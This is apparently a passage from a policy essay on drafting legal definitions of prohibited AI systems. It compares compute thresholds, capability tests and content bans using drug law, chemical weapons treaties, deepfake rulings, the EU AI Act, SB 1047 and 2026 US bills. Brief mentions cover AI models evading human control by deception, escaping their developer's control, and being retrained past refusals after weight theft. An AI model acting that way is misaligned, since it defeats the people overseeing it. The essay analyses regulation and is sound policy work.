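Prosecutors have to prove that a substance is psychoactive, but nobody can ethically give volunteers an unknown powder to find out. Laboratories identify the chemical and can test whether it acts on the same receptors in human cells as known drugs. An expert then explains to the court what the results imply for someone who takes the substance. The receptor test is a good proxy because pharmacologists understand fairly well how those receptors affect the brain. AI evaluators have no equally trusted way to infer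 what a model can do from its internal workings.

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, published in November 2018, compared outcomes before and after the ban on legal highs. By then, 31 "head shops", which sold these drugs and drug equipment, had closed and another 332 had stopped selling the drugs, according to The Week's *What are legal highs and has the government ban worked?*. Police made 492 arrests in the first six months and 1,523 seizures in 2017/18. Root's *Psychoactive drug use falls* (2018) counts 270 prosecutions and 170 convictions.

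The UN drugs office, UNODC, noted that use of new psychoactive substances fell considerably among adults, mainly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 took them. But street dealers took over the trade, selling stronger drugs at higher prices, and use of synthetic cannabinoids stayed high among prisoners and homeless people. Deaths linked to new psychoactive substances in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, but the Office for National Statistics counted 125 in 2018.

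Transform, a group that campaigns for drug law reform, objected in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) that new drugs were still appearing and so the cat-and-mouse game had continued. This is a fair criticism of the policy but not of the definition, because a new molecule no longer makes a sale legal. Shops stopped selling the drugs for that reason, while street dealers break the law. A functional ban on AI might divide developers in the same way, with established companies obeying it and covert groups ignoring it.

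The United States defines drug analogues by both structure and effect. As most courts read the federal Analogue Act of 1986, a substance is an analogue only if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on the two strictest federal schedules. Its effect must also be substantially similar or greater, or the seller must claim or intend it to be. The Act applies only to substances intended for human consumption.

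| Substance supplied | Older British list | Psychoactive Substances Act | US Analogue Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Legal | Legal only because of an exemption | Legal |
| A listed drug with a small chemical change | Legal unless the list covers the whole family | Banned | Banned if the court finds the structures similar |
| A new drug with a familiar effect but an unfamiliar structure | Legal | Banned | Legal |
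| A chemical relative of a listed drug with no effect | Legal unless the list covers the whole family | Legal | Banned only if the seller claims or intends an effect |

The American wording avoids a long list of exemptions, but sellers can escape it by finding a new chemical structure. Synthetic cannabinoids such as JWH-018 act on the same receptors as the active ingredient of cannabis, but their molecules look quite different, so Congress had to add them to the schedules in 2012. "Substantially similar" is also hard to apply. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado found the Act too vague to apply to one drug, partly because chemists disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough.

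A definition by structure can also cover too much. In 2016 British ministers listed a family of synthetic cannabinoids with a description so wide that it needed exceptions for ordinary medicines such as the cholesterol drug atorvastatin. The description still covered many research compounds until ministers narrowed it in 2019.

### Pictures that "appear to be" illegal

In US free speech law, "overbreadth" means that a statute prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may legitimately prohibit. A court can strike down the whole statute for this reason. Content definitions are the most exposed to this kind of challenge.

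A 1996 statute banned any sexually explicit picture, including a computer-generated one, that "is, or appears to be, of a minor". The Supreme Court struck down the words "appears to be" in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Earlier cases had allowed bans on sexually explicit pictures of real children because making them involved child abuse. Justice Kennedy wrote that purely computer-generated pictures had no such victim, and that the ban could extend to serious films in which adults play teenagers. The government argued that it needed the broad wording because defendants could otherwise claim that real pictures were computer-made. The Court answered that the state may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

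Congress responded in 2003 by narrowing its ban on computer-generated pictures to those "indistinguishable" from pictures of a real child. It also made it an offence to offer or request material as child pornography, whether or not the material is real. The Supreme Court upheld this offence in *United States v. Williams* (2008). The offence depends on what the speaker believes or wants someone else to believe, so it doesn't cover an ordinary film. Neither provision covers someone who openly offers obvious drawings, although obscenity law may still apply.

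Recent state laws on election deepfakes have mostly failed in court. California's AB 2839 prohibited "materially deceptive" election content. Fortune (2024) reported that a federal judge blocked most of it in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law was later struck down. According to AEI, the court accepted that digitally altered content raised a new question but saw no reason to depart from established free speech principles. A related law, AB 2655, required platforms to remove such content. It also failed, but The Washington Stand notes that the judge relied on federal law and did not address free speech.

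Hawaii's Act 191 had a better safeguard on paper, since it applied only to people who acted "recklessly", but it defined harm very broadly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the law as including a "risk of harming the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate". Much political satire is meant to do such harm, and satirists usually know that a video may hurt a candidate, so the recklessness requirement couldn't make up for the broad definition. Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down in January 2026, finding that it discriminated by content and speaker, according to The Washington Times (2026).

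Minnesota's ban on nudification took effect on 1 August 2026. It prohibits software developers, among others, from letting users make realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, calling the law an overbroad ban on speech. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it in September because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region suspended the law during the appeal in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). These rulings do not yet show whether such a ban on tools covers too much speech.

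### Knowing in advance what is illegal

A definition that covers no valued lawful activity can still be unfair if people cannot tell what it covers. American courts strike down a criminal law as vague if ordinary people cannot understand what it prohibits, or if it is so open-ended that police and prosecutors can decide that for themselves. Judges would closely read the superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar proposed because, according to Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With 'Corporate Death Penalty'*, it would impose both prison terms and a "corporate death penalty".

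Under *Williams*, a law is vague if nobody can say exactly which fact the prosecutor has to prove, not merely because that fact is hard to prove. Suppose a law banned models with a 50 percent time horizon above eight hours on a published test. Claude Opus 4.6 might fall on either side, since its estimated range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but everyone would know what had to be proved. A ban on AI that "exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks" has a worse problem, because it doesn't specify which people or domains count, and better measurement can't settle that.

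The "can easily be modified" clause in the first summary from Sanders and Casar adds another difficulty, because a court would have to judge a system that nobody had built. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing rule for crimes that present "a serious potential risk of physical injury" because it gave judges a similar task. They had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and then estimate its risk. The Court did not object to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A ban would therefore be safer if the prosecutor had to produce the modified system and show how little work the modification took.

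The EU's principle of legal certainty also requires clear and foreseeable rules, especially for crimes, but European judges more readily accept that people may need expert advice to understand them. *Cantoni v. France* (1996) concerned a supermarket manager convicted of selling products, such as vitamin C, that only pharmacists could sell. French law defined medicines partly by their effects. The European Court of Human Rights, whose case law guides EU courts on this point, held that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, and that professionals should take special care. An AI company could afford the advice, but the first one prosecuted for building superintelligence would have no earlier rulings to consult, whereas the manager's lawyers could have looked up French rulings on similar products.

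Legislators also have to decide what the developer must have known. American courts usually read a knowledge requirement into serious crimes even when the statute doesn't mention one. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the government had to prove that a man knew his rifle had the features that made it a machine gun. The table applies four possible standards to a developer whose model turns out to exceed a legal limit.

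| What the prosecutor must prove | Its own tests showed the breach | It suspected a breach and avoided testing | It never considered the question | It tested carefully and was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the model exceeds the limit | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| That it ought to have known | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| That it was reckless | Guilty | Guilty | Usually not guilty | Not guilty |
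| That it knew | Guilty | Guilty only if deliberate avoidance counts as knowledge | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Requiring knowledge is the best protection against unfair convictions, but it gives developers a reason not to check their systems. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though the prosecutor must then show that the defendant thought the fact highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it. A simpler fix is to keep the knowledge requirement in the main offence and make skipping the regulator's tests a separate offence.

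Advance rulings are another way to give notice. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a licensing rule for shops that sold items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, observing that a business may be able to clear up doubts by asking officials. An AI regulator could tell a developer whether a proposed model would be lawful, but the developer has to be able to rely on the answer. The inventor of the Akins Accelerator had a letter from the federal firearms bureau saying the device was not a machine gun. The bureau reversed its position in 2006, after sales had begun, and the inventor lost in court.

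A binding ruling protects honest developers, but a dishonest developer can describe a weaker model than it plans to build. The ruling should therefore cover only the model described, and lapse if later tests contradict the description. Before training, the regulator could approve a test plan and a stopping point with more confidence than it could predict the model's abilities.

### How much input definitions cover

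Input definitions usually give better notice, because a developer can calculate training compute in advance without consulting an expert on human intelligence. A limit on computing power also doesn't refer to the content of a model's output, so it would probably be easier to defend against a free speech challenge than a ban on deceptive content.

But an input definition may cover far more harmless systems than a functional one. MIRI's compute limit, for instance, would ban both a large translation model and a system for attacking networks. Definitions based on data can have the same fault, since a ban on models trained on virus sequences would stop work on vaccines as well as weapons.

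Here too, exemptions would make the law easier to evade. If the law exempted translation models from a compute limit, a developer could train a general model and call it a translator, since translating well requires a broad command of language. The regulator would then have to test what else the model could do. Without the exemption, a developer who really was building a translator would at least know from the start that the project was illegal. Under a functional ban, the same developer would probably be free to go ahead, but might spend heavily on training before finding out whether the model was legal.

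## Combining a simple filter with an output test

Many drafters have combined an easily counted input with a description of what the system can do, to give developers early notice without banning harmless models. How well this works depends mostly on whether the definition joins the two parts with "and" or "or".

### What "and" and "or" do

Suppose a compute limit misses 30 percent of dangerous models and wrongly catches 20 percent of harmless ones, while an ability test misses 10 percent and wrongly catches 5 percent. If their errors are independent, a legislature can get four different results from them.

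| The ban covers a model that | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| exceeds the compute limit | 30% | 20% |
| shows the ability in the test | 10% | 5% |
| does either | 3% | 24% |
| does both | 37% | 1% |

These numbers are invented and leave out deliberate evasion, which would make the difference larger. If the law joins the two parts of the definition with "and", a developer has to escape only the easier one, usually the compute limit, whereas with "or" the developer has to escape both.

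Some designs use neither "and" nor "or". Heim and Koessler favour compute as a first filter, and would then use capability tests to set developers' obligations. In a ban, this works like "and", because a model below the compute threshold is never tested. They accept that some small models are dangerous and would leave them partly to other rules. That is reasonable for a reporting duty, but a ban on a dangerous ability needs some way to cover small models too.

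They also suggest that regulators could impose precautions based on compute alone, as long as they can lift them if they prove unnecessary. The rule then applies above the compute threshold unless somebody shows that it shouldn't.

Drafters sometimes don't say how a definition's tests combine. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* defines frontier models by "a combination of thresholds" for computing power, computing cost, evaluation performance, revenue and research spending, which could mean that a developer must exceed all five or only some. This ambiguity does little harm in an outline, but in a statute the outcome of most cases would depend on which reading applied.

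### A presumption that the developer can contest

The EU's AI Act uses "unless" for the most powerful general-purpose models. Under Article 51, the legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls exceeding this threshold sufficient but not necessary for classification. It is not strictly sufficient, though, because Article 52 lets the provider contest the classification.

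For the model with 400 billion parameters, which takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the procedure would run like this:

1. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that the model will pass it. A company that has booked the chips may know this before training ends.
2. With the notification, the developer may argue that this model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
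3. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the classification stands.

The Commission can also classify a model that never reached 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the quality of the data, benchmark results and the number of users. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

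This power fills the gap that a compute filter alone leaves, but it depends on somebody noticing the small model. Developers have no duty to announce a model on compute grounds if it stays below the compute threshold.

The presumption is awkward for two reasons. First, the test in Article 51 is how capable a model is, but a provider contesting the presumption has to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The 400-billion-parameter model would be well behind the leading models of late 2026, which is good evidence about its capability but doesn't fully establish that it poses no systemic risk. Second, a developer who notifies the Commission during training has no finished model to test and must argue from the design, the data or a forecast.

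The definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones. When this comparison triggers safety duties, the threshold stays current as models improve, but in a ban it would have odd results. A law that prohibited every model matching the most advanced ones would prohibit the existing leaders as well as their successors. And if developers elsewhere kept going, a model that was illegal one year could become legal the next only because foreign models had overtaken it.

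The Act's rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, so the Commission first needed a filter to identify those. Its 2025 guidelines give an indicative criterion with two parts: training compute above 10²³ FLOP, and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The second part is a rough definition based on outputs, which anyone can check quickly. It excludes a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which the compute threshold alone would include.

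A speech transcriber of the same size meets both parts of the filter, since it produces text, but the guidelines exclude it from the category because it does only one job well. So even this two-part filter is a guide, and the legal question is still whether the model is general. The language condition is still attractive for a ban on dangerous general models, because it removes many harmless systems with little effort and a developer could hardly build a general assistant that produced no language.

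### How SB 1047 changed direction

The May 2024 text of California's SB 1047, which was later vetoed, covered models that either were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The final text required both more than 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million.

The two versions covered almost the same models at first, because training with 10²⁶ operations cost more than $100 million. An H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed would need about 70 million hours for that much training, which comes to about $200 million at $3 an hour. The overlap would have shrunk as technology improved.

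| Later development | May 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| A better method reaches the same performance with 10²⁵ operations | Covers the model | Misses the model |
| Chip rents fall by two-thirds, so 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million | Covers the model | Misses the model |

Over time, the May text would probably have covered many models that had become ordinary, while the final text would probably have missed some that were still dangerous.

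From 2027, the final text would have let a state agency change the compute threshold but not the $100 million threshold. If the definition was missing powerful models, lowering the compute threshold could have had no effect, because the $100 million threshold would still have excluded them.

The May version was also flawed, because it relied on courts comparing later models with a 2024 model that had used 10²⁶ operations. According to *Legal Considerations*, the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations or fewer. The 10²⁶ model may therefore never have existed, and experts would have had to estimate how well it would have done.

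In his September 2024 veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

His first objection fits the final text well. The May version would have partly addressed it by covering smaller models whose general performance equalled that of larger ones. But neither version would have covered a small specialised model that was excellent at hacking and poor at everything else, because it would have scored badly on general benchmarks. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold, but missing a small model matters less in a law that is mainly about transparency.

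### A definition and its placeholder

Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until January 2025, contained two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The main one joined several inputs to an ability. The model had to:

- learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data without human labels)
- have at least tens of billions of parameters
- be useful in a wide range of contexts
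- perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting flaws in computers automatically, and evading human control by deception.

Companies could tell whether they had to report without applying this definition. The order required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and keep them current. Until it did, a placeholder threshold of 10²⁶ operations applied, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but never completed it, so the placeholder lasted as long as the order.

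The placeholder should have approximated the main definition, but it covered some different models. A model trained only on genetic sequences could fall outside the main definition, because it has arguably not learned from "broad data" and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters, yet the placeholder could still require its developer to report. Conversely, a language model trained with 10²⁵ operations could meet the main definition without triggering a report. This mismatch was tolerable in a reporting rule. If the order had banned these models, however, the placeholder would have determined which ones were illegal, even where it differed from the definition that described the danger.

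A special rule for dangerous subjects can become nearly useless if it also requires a large amount of training compute, as in a Senate bill of the same period. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) covered models available to American users if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the model was either general-purpose or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive or nuclear materials, or cyber capabilities. The drafters evidently wanted to cover specialised models, but hardly any specialised biology model needs that much compute, so the condition about biology would have added almost nothing. The executive order had avoided this problem by setting a compute threshold a thousand times lower for such models.

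### Nerve agents by purpose and by list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, separates the ban from the filter more clearly than any of the AI texts. Article II defines chemical weapons without naming specific chemicals. It covers every toxic chemical, and every chemical used to make one, unless the chemical is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose.

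The treaty then lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors visit. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them altogether. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, and states must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of one of them a year. States must also declare plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals.

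A chemical can be illegal as a weapon even if it isn't on the lists. Chlorine is unlisted, because water companies and factories use it widely, but filling a bomb with it still breaches the treaty. The 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, violated the treaty even though the Novichok nerve agent used there wasn't yet listed. Member states added the Novichok families to Schedule 1 in 2019 and have had to declare them since June 2020.

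An AI treaty could copy this structure by banning a dangerous function in general terms and using compute to decide which sites to inspect. If the compute figure became outdated, inspectors would go to the wrong sites, but systems with the banned function would still be illegal. MIRI's draft agreement partly follows this structure, but its compute limits are themselves prohibitions.

Purpose is a weaker guide for AI than for chemicals. The condition about quantities works so well because a tonne of sarin has no civilian use. A general model that can attack networks can also repair them and write poetry, and its developer can truthfully claim all of these purposes. The closest equivalent to quantity might be who has the model and how many copies they run. A security firm that tests its clients' networks needs a few copies, while a group secretly running 10,000 would have to justify that number.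 But once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can count the copies.

US chemical law uses a different filter. The Toxic Substances Control Act restricts the manufacture of any "new chemical substance", meaning one that isn't on a list the Environmental Protection Agency keeps. *Legal Considerations* suggests that a definition of frontier models could likewise be based on unfamiliarity, so that it stops covering models as regulators come to understand them. This would at least direct tests to the models officials know least about. But it is harder to judge whether a slightly retrained model is new than to check whether a molecule is on a list. Somebody would have to decide how large a change makes a model new, probably by using compute or test scores.

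### Three bills and an order

By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and give the government power to block dangerous models. Under all three, a filter determines whose models are assessed, and the decision to block a particular model depends on an assessment of its danger.

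The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, joined its conditions with "and". A frontier model had to learn from a broad data set, be designed for generality, adapt to many tasks and use more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Money then divided the developers:

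- A *large* developer had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It had to publish and follow a safety framework.
- A *very large* developer had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion. Licensed outside organisations also had to assess how well it controlled catastrophic risk.

The bill described catastrophic risk by effects, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident in which a model gave "not publicly available" help with a weapon. That phrase compares the model's help with what is already public, a comparison that "uplift" lacks in the Sanders–Casar bill. But the assessment would not have covered a small company with a dangerous model. Magic's $4 million run used about a hundredth of the compute figure, and such a company could also fall below both spending thresholds.

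The July bill let the Commerce Department raise the compute figure but not lower it. It also required the department to set the figure so that it covered the models that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. These provisions conflict, because better algorithms are the main reason to lower the figure. If a dangerous model were trained with 10²⁵ operations, the department would have been required to cover it but unable to do so. The sponsors probably ruled out lowering the figure to reassure small companies that the law would never be extended to them.

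Trahan has since released a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. It is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. The filter matters more in a licensing system like this than in a reporting rule, because a model below it needs no approval, while releasing one above it is illegal until the regulator approves it.

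The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before the companies' own staff use them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes a bill "built to adapt as the technology changes", with "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

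The bill's most original clause would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. The regulator could therefore use either kind of definition. A bound on growth in capabilities is harder to apply because no existing scale of AI ability has equal steps, so the regulator could begin with inputs and move to capabilities if the tests improve. Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power would apply almost at once.

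The government has stopped models without publishing a definition of prohibited systems. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to top models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

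An order against named models is fully measurable and catches nothing by accident. Anthropic knew which two models it had to withdraw. But another developer can't learn from the order which ability, compute figure or incident would bring its model under control, and Anthropic couldn't tell how to build a successor that would be safe from a similar order. This may be acceptable for a few weeks in an emergency, but as a permanent arrangement it would give developers no fair notice. Hashim and colleagues remark that MONITOR would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, which would be an improvement if the formal version defined what it covered.

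### Who may move the line

Every one of these filters needs updating, and the texts give that job to different people.

| Text | How it joins the parts | Who may change the compute figure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute creates a presumption of high capability | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |
| SB 1047, final text | Compute and cost | A state agency, from 2027 |
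| Executive Order 14110 | Compute stands in for a capability definition | The Commerce Department, which could also choose other technical conditions |
| 2024 Senate bill | Compute, and either generality or a dangerous subject | Congress, after recommendations from the Commerce Department every two years |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Compute and generality | The Commerce Department, upward only |

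American agencies have had less freedom to fill in definitions since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024. The ruling ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with electric motors. Congress had told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for a "small electric motor", and in 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. In 2011 a federal court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's answer. Today the court would choose the better of the two readings, so a regulator could lose years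 of standards built on its own reading.

The same could happen to "frontier model" or "superintelligence". Suppose Congress had enacted SB 1047's May wording, which compared a model's performance to that of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, and an agency announced that 10²⁵ operations were now enough to match it. A developer could sue, and a judge would decide what the statute required.

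Congress can prevent this by expressly telling an agency to define the term, but the instruction has to be broad enough. The July FRONTIER text authorised changes only to the numbers, so the department couldn't have replaced compute with a test of ability even if compute had become a poor measure of it. A very broad instruction raises a problem under another doctrine. Courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance, and whether to ban the leading AI models would surely be such a question.

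Congress can delegate decisions about what a law covers even when breaking that law is a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add a new designer drug to the list of controlled substances, which made it a crime to manufacture the drug. The statute listed the factors the Attorney General had to consider and required a finding of imminent hazard to public safety. A similar power over AI abilities, with published findings and an expiry date, would probably have a good chance of being upheld.

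Delay is the more common problem. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, answer them and wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. This process can take from several months to several years, and White House review may add several months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a compute threshold that takes two years to adopt will be nine times too high when it takes effect. Agencies can skip some steps for good cause. The Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual waiting period for part of its October 2023 chip rules. Congress could also write a faster procedure into a statute.

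### Four systems, four definitions

To compare the designs, suppose a legislature wants to ban AI systems that can break into a company's network without human help. It considers four drafts:

- **Compute:** a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
- **Content:** a system that breaks into networks without their owners' permission.
- **Capability:** a model that can break into a standard test network, if necessary after modifications costing up to $20,000.
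- **Combined:** a model that fails the capability test. A language model above 10²⁵ FLOP must stay off the market until it passes, and the regulator may call in any other model for testing.

| System | Compute | Content | Capability | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, can't hack | Banned | Legal | Legal | On hold, then legal |
| Specialised hacking model, 10²³ FLOP | Legal | Banned after its first attack | Banned | Banned, but the regulator has to find it |
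| Student model, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which learned to hack from a banned model's answers | Legal | Banned after its first attack | Banned | Banned, but the regulator has to find it |
| General assistant, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, can hack but refuses | Banned | Legal while the safeguards work | Banned | On hold, then banned |

The compute draft misclassifies the first three systems. It arguably classifies the assistant correctly, but only by luck, since it would also ban an equally large assistant that couldn't hack.

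The combined draft delays the translation model instead of banning it. The developer knows from the start that a test is coming and what it will measure, but can't be certain that the model will pass. The burden on the developer depends on how long the regulator takes, so the law should set a deadline. A weather model of the same size wouldn't be delayed, because it produces no language.

The content draft can't be applied to the hacking model until the model has attacked someone, whereas the capability draft prohibits the model from the day it is able to attack. The difference may be small in practice if the developer works in secret, because no regulator tests a model it hasn't heard of. But the wording matters once the model is discovered, because under the combined draft as written, the developer has been breaking the law all along, like the makers of an unlisted nerve agent. If the law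 had prohibited only models that failed a test *after* the regulator called them in, the developer could have run the model legally until then.

The student model is harder to find than its size suggests, because it needn't look like a hacking tool. Its developer may have bought millions of answers from the teacher's owner, who could notice. A legislature could require companies with a model on hold to report bulk purchases of its answers, and could extend the hold to any student trained on them. These rules wouldn't help if the teacher's weights were public or its owner were abroad, and they should apply only to deliberate distillation.

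The drafts treat the general assistant differently because they test for different things. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers and the safeguards hold, customers can't use the model to break into anything, and the content draft seems right to allow it. If a thief copies the weights, the refusals may last only until the thief retrains the model. The capability and combined drafts are written for that second case, but they would also take the model away from people who use it to find holes in their own networks before an attacker does.

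A legislature that disliked this result could add a condition, so that the ban covered a model only if it had the ability and was available to people without a licence. Vetted security firms could then use the assistant under supervision, much as laboratories may hold small amounts of nerve agent for protective research. The condition would be only as effective as the company's security. It would also make no sense in a ban on systems that might escape their developer's control, because that danger exists before anyone outside the company has access.
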